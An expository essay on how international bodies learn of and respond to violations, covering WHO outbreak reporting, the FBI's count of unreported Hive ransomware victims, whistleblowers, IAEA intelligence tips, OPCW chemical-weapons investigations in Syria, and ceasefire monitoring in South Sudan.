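A government that discovers cholera has reasons to keep quiet, because other countries may stop buying its food and tourists may stay away. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency.

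The Regulations set no fine for silence. If $F$ is zero in the formula, a government that would suffer the same losses whether it reported or was found out gains from reporting only if discovery is certain. But governments can have other reasons to report. They can lose trust by concealing an outbreak, and WHO offers affected countries help such as laboratory tests and field teams.

Since the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, WHO has had explicit authority to use reports from newspapers, doctors and other unofficial sources without waiting for the government to report. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the government to confirm it, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that it had learned of from public sources. Chinese officials provided information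 on 3 January.

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines verification as information from the state itself "confirming the status of an event" on its territory. Unlike IAEA verification, this does not require independent evidence. WHO can offer to send a team, but it has no right to enter without consent. If the government declines and the danger is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

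Amendments that took effect for most states on 19 September 2025 did not change this. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments, mostly on grounds of national sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. In Britain, by contrast, a minister told Parliament that no proposal in the negotiations would have let WHO impose domestic decisions such as lockdowns (Department of Health and Social Care, *International Health Regulations amendments*, 2025).

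WHO used unofficial sources before the 2005 revision. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) examined 246 outbreaks that WHO had listed as potentially important between July 1997 and July 1999. The first report of 71% of these outbreaks came from an unofficial source. Unofficial sources were the most common even for cholera, plague and yellow fever, which governments already had to report.

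Later studies had similar results. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* (2015) found that informal sources were first to report 70% of outbreaks, but the median delay before an official report was only about 30 hours. When the first official report contained more information than the informal one, the median delay was almost seven days, so some of the delay may come from checking rather than concealment. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (2012) found that non-governmental sources reported ten days earlier on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, which the paper attributes to a lack of statistical power.

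WHO staff followed up 315 events, made up of the 246 listed outbreaks and 69 others, and could not substantiate only six of them, or about 2%. But they had first selected these events from a much larger number of incoming reports, so 2% is not the error rate of rumours in general. Their sources also gave more coverage to places with many journalists and to languages that search engines handled well. During the COVID-19 outbreak, informal reports revealed early cases outside the first city, but *SARS to novel coronavirus* says that one network, ProMed, found it increasingly hard to absorb all the information it received.

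### A group whose victims the FBI could count

Investigators can rarely measure the share of incidents that go unreported, but they could for the ransomware group Hive, which locked victims' computers and demanded payment for the key. In July 2022 the FBI secretly got into the group's control panel and could see whom it attacked. The FBI then compared those victims with the ones who had reported the attacks.

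Only about 20% of the Hive ransomware gang's victims reported to law enforcement over a seven-month period, FBI director Christopher Wray announced in January 2023 (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023). He did not give the number of victims behind this percentage or say whether it included reports to foreign police, which matters because Hive attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the US Department of Justice. The figure is a good measure of reporting among Hive's victims as the FBI saw them, but multiplying all reported ransomware attacks by five to estimate the true total would be a guess.

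Many victims of the Hive ransomware gang stayed silent, even though they had broken no rule by being attacked. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* suggests that companies pay quietly to avoid bad publicity. Victims also couldn't know how much reporting might help them, because the FBI could not advertise that it had Hive's decryption keys without alerting the gang. The FBI's help saved a Texas school district from paying a $5 million ransom. Agents also helped some victims who never reported, because they could identify them.

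A body that cannot break into a criminal network can sometimes estimate under-reporting by comparing two incomplete lists of attacks. Suppose the police know of 40 attacks and an insurer knows of 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The police then know of a fifth of the insurer's cases. If they also know of a fifth of all attacks, the total is about 200. This estimate is too low if companies that report to one are more likely to report to the other.

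### Employees who report their employer

When managers stay silent, an employee may not. Suppose that 20 people at a company know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

This chance is above the threshold of 0.23 in the earlier example, so the company would do better to report the violation itself. If only five people knew, the chance would be about 10%, and the company would do better to stay silent. Whistleblower protection can therefore produce reports from managers as well as staff, but a company with something to hide also has a reason to tell fewer people. Real employees don't decide independently. If the first one to speak up loses her job, the other 19 will notice and may be less willing to report.

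Protection laws usually forbid the employer to dismiss, demote or harass someone for making a report. That doesn't help an employee who can't prove why she lost her job, so European Union law requires the employer to show that it had another reason. Some laws also provide rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A reward can outweigh the loss of a career, but it also attracts weak claims that someone has to sort through. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend clear whistleblower protections in the AI industry too, as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

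These laws work because a government protects the employee from a company. A scientist who reveals her own government's secret weapons programme has no such protection at home. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, described the country's weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the NPT, so he was not reporting a breach of it, but his treatment could deter others from talking to inspectors.

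Some insiders wait until they have left the country, and inspectors must then decide whether to believe them. Hussein Kamel told them the truth about Iraq's destroyed stocks. Another Iraqi, codenamed Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his story to argue for war in 2003, but he later admitted that he had invented it. He had wanted asylum and the fall of Saddam, and an honest defector could easily have wanted the same things.

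### Natanz and the uses of a hostile source

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. The group was the political arm of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq (MEK), an armed organisation that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government and that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. The group said the information came from its own network inside Iran. Journalists later reported that Israeli intelligence had supplied the information, but this remains unproven.

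The IAEA did not need to settle that question before asking Iran about the site. After some delay, its Director General visited in February 2003 and saw a small pilot plant under construction and underground halls meant for some 50,000 centrifuges. Under the arrangement then in force, Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the unfinished building was not a breach in itself. But by asking follow-up questions, the inspectors found uranium imports and experiments that Iran should have declared and had not.

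Inspectors could test this tip because it named a place. Tips about intentions or past research are much harder to check. From 2005 the IAEA pursued the "alleged studies", its name for documents that described Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* repeats a report by the journalist Gareth Porter, who relied on a former German official, that an MEK member had given these papers to German intelligence in 2004. LobeLog concedes that nobody has proved any of the material false, but points out that Iran never saw all of it. The complaint is fair, because an accused state can't easily answer evidence it isn't allowed to read, but an inspectorate that showed everything might expose the person who supplied it.

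Monitoring bodies sometimes receive forged evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with other records and public information, and soon found that they were fake. One bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. Governments had circulated the story for months, and each repetition could look like confirmation even when it relied on the same forgery.

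### When governments share intelligence

The IAEA has depended more on outside information since its failure in Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, reports that over the previous two decades the agency came to rely less on what its own inspectors gathered in the field. Acton (2014) concludes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence sharing creates risks for both spies and inspectors but is critical to effective verification.

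A government that knows of a secret plant may not report it, because it could lose the agent who told it about the plant if the tip leaked. Suppose the government values exposing the plant at 10 and keeping the agent at 40, and thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of using the tip successfully. Sharing the tip then has an expected benefit of 5, so the government should share it only if the chance of losing the agent through a leak is below 12.5%.

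Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA once the agency had improved its protection of secrets. Better protection plausibly explains the increase, although the agency was changing in other ways after 1991, and governments were also more worried about secret plants. A body that publishes everything it receives may therefore receive less, which challenges the common belief that international bodies always work better when they are more open.

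Even with good protection, governments may not share everything. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules, because it reveals how many states are cheating and makes each violator look more threatening to its neighbours. Governments that want to preserve the rules may therefore expose some violators and keep quiet about others. They may also keep quiet to protect an ally. As a result, inspectors who depend on governments' tips will know more about the enemies of countries with good intelligence services than about those countries' allies.

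Inspectors can limit this bias by treating a tip as a reason to look rather than as a finding. They can check whether two tips share an origin, compare tips with satellite images and trade records, and choose some places to examine without relying on tips. These checks require staff and access. When Iran stopped complementary access in 2021, it also made false accusations harder for inspectors to identify.

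### What makes a channel work

People are more likely to report when they know whom to tell. Each WHO member has a national office, called the focal point, that WHO can reach at any hour, and WHO maintains its own contact points for members. These arrangements prevent the kind of confusion that AOPA describes at the FAA in 1974.

A deadline makes late reports easier to identify, but its effect depends on when it starts to run. Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of their own assessment, so a slow assessment postpones the duty. The FAA's ten-day limit runs from the violation, or from when the person should have known about it, so deliberate ignorance is less likely to extend it. A very short deadline can also produce a report with little detail. Asking for a brief notice first and details later lets people report quickly without sacrificing accuracy.

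Protection for reporters has to be credible as well as generous. In 2012, NASA's programme director said that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports. When a report arrives, an analyst may telephone the sender to clarify a detail, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender and eventually destroys the original.

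An acknowledgement tells people that their report arrived, and it can protect them later. When a pilot files a report, NASA sends back the strip from the top of the form with the pilot's name and the date on it. The pilot can show the strip to the FAA to prove that the report was on time, and NASA keeps no copy of the name. A 2019 European Union directive requires larger employers to acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days.

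The same directive gives employers up to three months to tell the whistleblower what they have done about the report. NASA gives most of its feedback to the whole profession, through a monthly newsletter with excerpts from reports and through alerts to whoever can fix a hazard. It had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and in 2023 about 408 new reports arrived every working day.

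## Establishing what happened and who did it: chemical weapons in Syria

When a gas attack on a town is reported, investigators need to establish whether it happened and who carried it out. In Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, governments gave these questions to different investigators, and for long periods nobody had the authority to determine who was responsible.

### A declaration with gaps

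On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped negotiate a deal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. It then had 30 days to declare all its weapons and related facilities, according to Al-Bab (2026), a blog on Arab affairs.

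Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 41 facilities at 23 sites. By June 2014, in the middle of the war, a joint mission of the United Nations and the OPCW had shipped the chemicals out of the country for destruction. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Al-Bab (2025) points out that the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared. Many people nevertheless concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

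In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to compare Syria's declaration with documents, interviews and samples. The team kept finding discrepancies, such as traces of nerve agent in places where Syria had declared no work on it, and Syria amended its declaration several times. In *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW reports that only seven of the 26 issues raised since 2014 have been resolved. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

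Showing that a declaration is incomplete is much easier than finding what is missing. A trace of sarin on a laboratory floor can disprove a claim that nobody handled sarin there, but it doesn't show how much there was or where it went. Other members could have demanded a challenge inspection of a suspect building, but none did.

### How an allegation becomes a finding

The OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014, after reports that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on villages. Checking declared stocks could not have shown whether these reports were true, because chlorine has many legal uses and a state breaks the convention only when it uses chlorine as a weapon.

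The mission first screens news reports, videos and hospital records to decide whether an allegation is credible enough to pursue. Then it interviews survivors, doctors and rescuers separately. Symptoms help narrow down the chemical, since sarin shrinks the pupils to pinpoints while chlorine burns the eyes and lungs. Investigators compare the accounts with one another, with medical files and with the weather that day, since gas heavier than air should drift downwind and collect in basements. Agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence if they have already talked to one another.

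Samples can confirm what witnesses describe. Sarin evaporates quickly, but it breaks down into a compound that can remain in soil for a long time and has almost no other source. Sarin also binds to an enzyme in the blood, where laboratories can detect it for several weeks. Chlorine use is harder to prove because the gas leaves mostly chloride, which is also in table salt. Chemists look instead for compounds that form when chlorine gas reacts with materials such as wood, although bleach and wood preservatives can produce some of the same compounds.

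An inspector who takes a sample photographs the spot, seals the container and starts a record, called the chain of custody, of everyone who handles it afterwards. OPCW staff later divide the sample and send parts of it to at least two laboratories that have passed the organisation's tests. The staff also send control samples, some clean and some deliberately contaminated, without telling the laboratories which are which.

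A second laboratory guards against mistakes by the first, but not against tampering before the chain of custody began. If someone put sarin in the soil before giving it to the inspectors, both laboratories will correctly find it.

The mission does not need as much proof as a criminal court would. Its more recent reports assess whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone used a chemical as a weapon. It does not always find such grounds. In October 2020, for example, it reported that it could not establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Saraqib in 2016, as opponents of the government had alleged, or in Aleppo in 2018, as the government had alleged.

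### Arriving late, or working from abroad

A UN team was already in Damascus when the rockets hit Ghouta, but it took five days to reach the area. It collected soil, examined rocket parts and took blood from survivors. In May 2014, a bomb struck the Fact-Finding Mission's convoy on the way to a village, and gunmen briefly held some of the team. Without samples of its own from the sites, the mission then interviewed witnesses outside Syria and concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine in three villages.

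In April 2017, sarin killed at least 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The mission judged the town too dangerous to visit, but in Turkey its staff attended autopsies and watched doctors take blood from survivors. They could therefore vouch for those samples from the start, but not for soil that others had brought from the town. Samples from the Syrian government also contained sarin. This agreement between enemies made it unlikely that one side had tampered with its samples, but it didn't rule out that someone had staged the release.

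Inspectors entered Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018, but only two weeks after the reported attack and after government forces had taken the town. Residents had buried the dead, and many people could have moved the two gas cylinders that had apparently caused the deaths. The mission found no nerve agent but concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. The OPCW told Syria not to move the cylinders, but in 2021 Syria reported that an attack had destroyed them at a site about 60 km from where inspectors had last seen them.

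Delay usually hinders identifying the attacker more than it hinders the chemical analysis. A compound in the soil may last for weeks, but the position of a cylinder on a roof, which can indicate whether it fell from a helicopter, is lost as soon as someone moves it.

### Why the first missions named nobody

The UN team in Ghouta and the Fact-Finding Mission had authority to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. Inspectors needed the Syrian government's consent to work in the country, and its ally Russia could veto a broader mandate in the Security Council. The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine accepted a similar limit. There was also a scientific case for separating the two questions, because a chemist can identify sarin without knowing who used it.

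The UN report on Ghouta gave the direction from which rockets had arrived at two places. To work out where they had been fired from, journalists and human rights researchers traced these directions back on a map to where the lines crossed, near an army base. Others objected that one type of rocket could not have flown that far. The UN team had no mandate to settle the question, so the dispute continued without an official answer.

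### The joint mechanism and the veto

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. It examined cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, and tested competing explanations for each.

The investigators considered whether the sarin at Khan Shaykhun came from a bomb dropped by an aircraft or a device set off on the ground. They studied the crater, videos, witness statements and aircraft movements. They also had laboratories compare impurities in the sarin with those in a precursor, an ingredient for making it, from Syria's declared stock. Different production methods leave different impurities, and these matched. The match suggested that the Syrian government had made the sarin, though rebels might in principle have stolen it. The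 mechanism held the government responsible based on this match and the evidence of an air attack.

By October 2017 the mechanism had attributed four attacks, three of them with chlorine, to the government and two, both with sulphur mustard, to the armed group Islamic State. Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal three times that October and November, and it closed.

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples when they visited the Shayrat airbase, the suspected origin of the flight. The investigators replied that a visit to the town would be dangerous and of limited value because people had disturbed the crater and later filled it with concrete. Russia's complaint about Shayrat was reasonable, since samples from the airbase might have been useful. But the veto closed the only international body with a mandate to go back and take them.

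### A new team without a veto

The UN Security Council's permanent members have no veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020, on three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that Syrian air force jets had dropped sarin bombs on two days and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on a third. In later reports, it blamed the air force for attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for one on Marea in 2015. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, the team had issued five reports by January 2026, naming those responsible in seven cases.

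Russia and Syria argued that the convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame and that the 2018 vote gave it work that belongs to the Security Council. Supporters of the vote replied that the convention makes its members responsible for compliance, which they can hardly judge without knowing who carried out an attack. The objection had some basis, since the convention does not mention an attribution team, but accepting it would have returned the question to the Security Council, where Russia could block any answer.

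The two governments also criticised the team for working from abroad and relying on witnesses from opposition areas. Syria's complaint is weaker because Syria had refused to let the team in. But the refusal didn't make the remaining evidence any better, and the team still had to corroborate what those witnesses said. The team's standard was again reasonable grounds, so its reports alone would not justify convicting anyone.

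The most awkward criticism came from inside the OPCW. In 2019 someone leaked an assessment in which one of its engineers argued that the Douma cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. A second former inspector also disputed how the mission had reached its conclusion. The OPCW's head replied that neither man had all the evidence and that much of the analysis was done later. In 2023 the attribution team, with help from outside experts, concluded that at least one air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people. That work answers much of the engineer's argument. The OPCW might have persuaded more people in 2019 if it had published his assessment itself and explained what was wrong with it.

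### What suspension changed

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and all the chemical weapons it still held, and to resolve the open issues in its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria could no longer vote in the organisation, stand for election to the Council or hold office. Newsday reports that no member had received such a sanction before.

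The suspension left Syria's obligations in place and created no new way to enforce them. Assad's government still did not complete the declaration, and it held up further talks with the Declaration Assessment Team by refusing a visa to one of the team's experts. There is also no good evidence that the suspension stopped attacks, since the latest attack that the OPCW has attributed to the government, at Douma, took place three years before the vote. The suspension did put most of the voting members on record as accepting that Syria had broken the convention, but that probably mattered little to a government already under heavy sanctions.

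Syria regained its rights only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Under the 2021 decision, it first had to complete everything demanded in 2020. In November 2025 the members let the Executive Council decide on the basis of progress instead, as the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) records. By May 2026 Syria had still completed none of the 2020 demands, but the Council restored its rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* quotes the members' reason, "a significant change in circumstances". It made little sense to keep punishing a government that was opening its predecessor's sites, but the Council did relax the original condition.

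### What inspectors found after Assad

The new government let inspectors visit places that Assad's government had kept from them. The table compares the old declaration with what the OPCW had reported by May 2026 and what a UN official told the Security Council that September. The official's remarks come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

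| | Declared under Assad | Reported since his fall |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 26 | More than 100 others that may have been involved |
| Production facilities | 27 | 1 more |
| Munitions | About 1,230, unfilled | Dozens more |
| Issues resolved | 7 of 26 | Still 7 of 26 |

The inspectors had been right that the declaration was incomplete. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) reports that Syria counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 munitions like the Ghouta rockets. Laboratories also detected two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels.

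These discoveries don't yet confirm the larger fear that Syria kept large quantities of chemical agent. The 42 bombs that Syria destroyed under OPCW supervision in August 2026 were empty. Syria also added two storage facilities to its declaration that June, and its foreign minister listed them among the things Assad had concealed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. But the UN official said Syria was now using them to store the newly found material, so they are poor evidence of what Assad hid.

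The figure of more than 100 counts places to check, not weapons sites that inspectors had missed. By January 2026 inspectors had visited 19 locations, 15 of them undeclared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). By May they had visited more than 20, and the OPCW thought that at least four should perhaps have been declared. Inspectors went to some high-priority places first, so the same proportion may not hold for the rest. The published figures also don't show how many of the places the OPCW already suspected before Assad fell, so it is impossible to separate the sites it had missed from those it knew about but couldn't enter.

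The munitions make the earlier findings on responsibility more credible. Investigators had identified the Ltamenah bomb type largely from fragments, and similar bombs have now been found whole. cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* places the discoveries around Hama, Homs and Latakia, in former strongholds of Assad's government. These locations are what one would expect if his forces had owned the weapons, but they don't show who ordered or flew a particular attack.

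Russia remains unconvinced, and told the Council in September that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war, that Islamic State had also used chemical weapons, and that the OPCW had not backed its accusations with clear evidence. The OPCW has considered whether Islamic State was responsible, and blamed it for one attack. Rebels might have captured some munitions, but they had no air force to drop bombs. A better reason for caution is that the new government gains from evidence against Assad and controlled many of the sites before inspectors arrived. Checking records against interviews with people who worked in the programme can help investigators test whether the weapons were Assad's.

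Even full cooperation has not resolved any of the 19 open issues. Some of the first five sites that inspectors visited in March 2025 had already been looted or bombed, according to Levant News' *Damascus Reveals Secret Chemical Weapons Sites of Previous Regime* (2025). After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. The bombing may have removed a danger, but it probably also destroyed evidence. At another location, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW as doubting that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

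Access can lapse even when the host government wants the inspectors there. The inspectors left Syria for several weeks in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that deployments to Syria would pause in December because the organisation was short of money. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* attributes the shortfall largely to unpaid American contributions.

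## What happens after a violation is found

When American and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, much of the debate was about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen after a violation was detected, in his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". He argued that a government thinking of cheating also considers what others would do if they found out. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that even very likely detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

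Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, divided the possible reactions to a violation into four kinds: an outcry in world opinion, a political response by the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and steps that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He also thought sanctions would be hard to keep up, since the injured government might not want to endanger more promising policies over a past violation.

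Iklé argued that a response must do more than restore the old situation if it is to deter violations. If a state tests a bomb in secret and its rival, on finding out, only resumes its own tests, the cheat is no worse off than if there had never been a treaty, and it would have gained if nobody had noticed. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Any chance of escaping detection, however small, makes such a gamble worth taking. But a stronger response also harms the injured country, which has to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous arms race, so a violator may reasonably doubt that it will respond that way.

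Doubt about whether governments will respond matters as much as the size of the penalty. In the earlier example of a penalty three times the gain, a 25% chance of punishment was enough to deter. If governments respond to only one in five detected violations, the chance of punishment is just 20% even when every violation is detected.

### Who can respond, and how

| Response | Who decides | Example |
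|---|---|---|
| Private demand | The monitoring body | WHO asks a government to confirm an outbreak |
| Publication | The monitoring body, if its mandate allows | Daily reports on the fighting in Ukraine |
| Referral | The body's governing board | The IAEA Board reports North Korea to the Security Council, 1993 |
| Loss of rights | The member states | The OPCW suspends Syria's vote, 2021 |
| Sanctions | The Security Council, or governments on their own | UN sanctions on Iran |
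| Force | The Security Council, or governments without its approval | The bombing of Iraq, December 1998 |

A monitoring body controls at most the first two responses. Any response that can do a violator much harm requires a decision by governments, some of which may trade with the violator or depend on it for security.

A private demand lets a government correct a mistake without public embarrassment, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Publishing the finding makes a quiet settlement harder but gives other governments grounds to act. Sanctions put pressure on a violator only if it believes complying would end them. Force can destroy both the weapons and the evidence, as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants showed.

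By 2001 governments had many more of these tools than in Iklé's day, but Roberts found few cases in which they had brought a violator back into compliance, except after a change of regime, as in Russia. Syria has since become another such case. However, Iraq, one of his two main examples of failure, had already given up its banned weapons by 2001, with Saddam still in power.

### South Sudan's monitors

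Ceasefire monitors in South Sudan could name the side that had broken the truce, which the OSCE's mission in Ukraine could not do. Civil war began in South Sudan in December 2013 between the forces of President Salva Kiir and those of his rival Riek Machar. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), a group of East African states that includes South Sudan, mediated a truce in January 2014 and sent monitors to check it.

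Verjee (2019), who had advised the mediators, drew on more than ninety interviews for *Ceasefire Monitoring in South Sudan 2014–2019*, a study for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). In five years the monitors documented more than a hundred significant violations, and he thinks several hundred more probably took place. Donors spent over $130 million on the mission, with most of the money coming from the United States.

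USIP's *To Aid South Sudan's Cease-fire, Increase Transparency* analysed the monitors' published reports from April 2014 to August 2018. The monitors held government forces responsible in nearly 58% of incidents and the opposition in nearly 47%, sometimes blaming both for the same incident. The average time from the end of an incident to a finished report was 10 days in 2014 and 16 in 2015. In 2016 it exceeded 100 days, partly because the peace agreement collapsed and interrupted the work for months. It then fell to about 49 days in 2017 and 33 in the first eight months of 2018.

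Slow reports weaken deterrence, because commanders see no consequence for one attack before they plan the next. But a former American diplomat told Verjee that a report for a court takes time and trained investigators, while a quick account is enough if foreign governments only need to know how to react. The mission never decided which kind of report it was producing. Monitors didn't know what standard of proof to apply, and lawyers whom Verjee consulted thought the reports inadequate for any trial.

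For the first eight months of the war, IGAD's mediators published none of the findings. They released summaries in August 2014 and full reports from mid-2015. Publication stopped in July 2016, when fighting resumed, and restarted in February 2017. It stopped again during new peace talks, pending approval by IGAD's foreign ministers. From September 2018, the mission no longer issued reports on individual incidents.

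The mediators made little use of the findings in private either. "The mediation never used the reports," a former official told Verjee. One monitor recalled an order to leave a violation out. Another person, who had helped to prepare the reports, estimated that the mission's chairman rejected 30% of the drafts, and that most of the rejected drafts blamed the government. If this one person's recollection is roughly right, the government's true share of the violations was higher than 58%.

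A mediator who needs two leaders to sign an agreement has reason not to accuse either of them. IGAD's members also had their own interests. Ugandan troops were fighting on the government's side, and a former observer remembered having breakfast with them in the same hotel in Juba, the capital, while the mission ignored what they were doing. Officers from other member states used the mission to gather intelligence for their own governments.

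In August 2014 fighters under the opposition commander Peter Gadet seized a helicopter carrying six monitors and three crew. They marched their captives across rough country for about eight hours, and a government officer attached to the team died on the way. IGAD condemned the kidnapping and sent the opposition a formal protest, but took no substantial action. In December 2018 government security officers detained three monitors and robbed, blindfolded and beat them. Verjee thinks the weak response to the first attack may have encouraged the second.

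The Security Council did sanction some violators. In July 2015 it froze the assets of six commanders from both sides, including Gadet, and banned them from travelling. It added an arms embargo in 2018. But no rule linked these measures to the monitors' findings, so a commander had no reason to expect that a bad report would lead to sanctions.

Verjee's interviewees disagreed about whether the reports restrained anyone. Several monitors doubted that they had deterred anything, while some diplomats saw a small effect. A South Sudanese politician said that "nobody wants to be blamed for fighting", and every party at some point bothered to deny a finding. The parties also paid attention to some specific recommendations, such as withdrawing troops from places where they kept clashing. This suggests that the monitors had some influence when they asked for something a commander could do, so the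 lack of penalties can't fully explain the monitors' record.

### The mission runs out of money

Under a new peace agreement in 2018, Machar returned to a government led by Kiir, and the monitors stayed. In 2019 Verjee wrote that the mission seemed likely to continue indefinitely, or until donors grew tired of it, and donor money has now run out.

In January 2026 the mission closed three of its six field teams. Atem (2026), in *Monitoring body records 87 ceasefire violations in January*, reports that the mission still named the army as responsible for bombing civilian areas that month. But delays in flight clearances forced it to cancel five high-priority missions, and it completed only one long-range patrol. It had recorded 407 alleged violations in six months, according to Eye Radio's *CTSAMVM chief demands recommitment to ceasefire as peace monitoring downsizes* (2026). It documented only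 about a hundred violations in its first five years, but most of the difference may be because that figure counts completed investigations, while the recent one counts allegations.

Eye Radio's *CTSAMVM* (2026) reports that the monthly count of allegations fell from 87 in January to 29 in April. But a mission with half its teams would probably have recorded fewer allegations even if the number of violations had not fallen.

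Meanwhile, the agreement the monitors were checking broke down. A UN human rights inquiry found that the country's leaders were "systematically dismantling" it and that forces under the ruling party's command were now most responsible for attacks on civilians, according to Zawya's *United Nations (UN) inquiry finds South Sudan's political and military leaders* (2026). Machol and Lederer (2026) report in *South Sudan's Elections Next Month Risk Unraveling a Fragile Peace, Envoys Warn* that Kiir dissolved the power-sharing government in September, with Machar under house arrest and on trial for treason. Political violence killed 3,250 people between 1 January and 22 November, according to a count cited in Enquête+'s *Moins de moyens pour l'ONU à l'approche du scrutin*.

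In October the government's representative at the mission asked it to verify and report violations faster, so that facts came out before rumours spread (Xinhua's *South Sudan ceasefire monitors raise alarm over election security*, 2026). On 3 December the mission's chairman announced that all monitoring, verification and reporting would stop on 31 December for lack of donor funding (Xinhua's *South Sudan ceasefire monitors face operation shutdown over funding shortfall*, 2026). South Sudan plans to hold its first national election six weeks later.

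### The UN panel on North Korea

The UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea, by contrast, ended because a single government voted against it. The Security Council created the panel in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test, to help a committee of Council members oversee the sanctions. Its eight experts included nationals of all five permanent members. They collected evidence from governments, shipping records and companies, and regularly published what they found.

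The panel's reports described oil transfers between ships at sea, illegal coal exports and thefts by hackers. In March 2024 the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, which had brought North Korea about $3 billion. It was also looking into reports that North Korea was supplying weapons to Russia for the war in Ukraine.

The panel could recommend that the committee add a company or a ship to the sanctions list, but the committee decided by consensus, so China or Russia could block the listing. In May 2022 both countries vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in the Security Council. The panel's reports therefore had less and less effect within the UN even before the panel closed, though individual governments could still use them to support their own sanctions.

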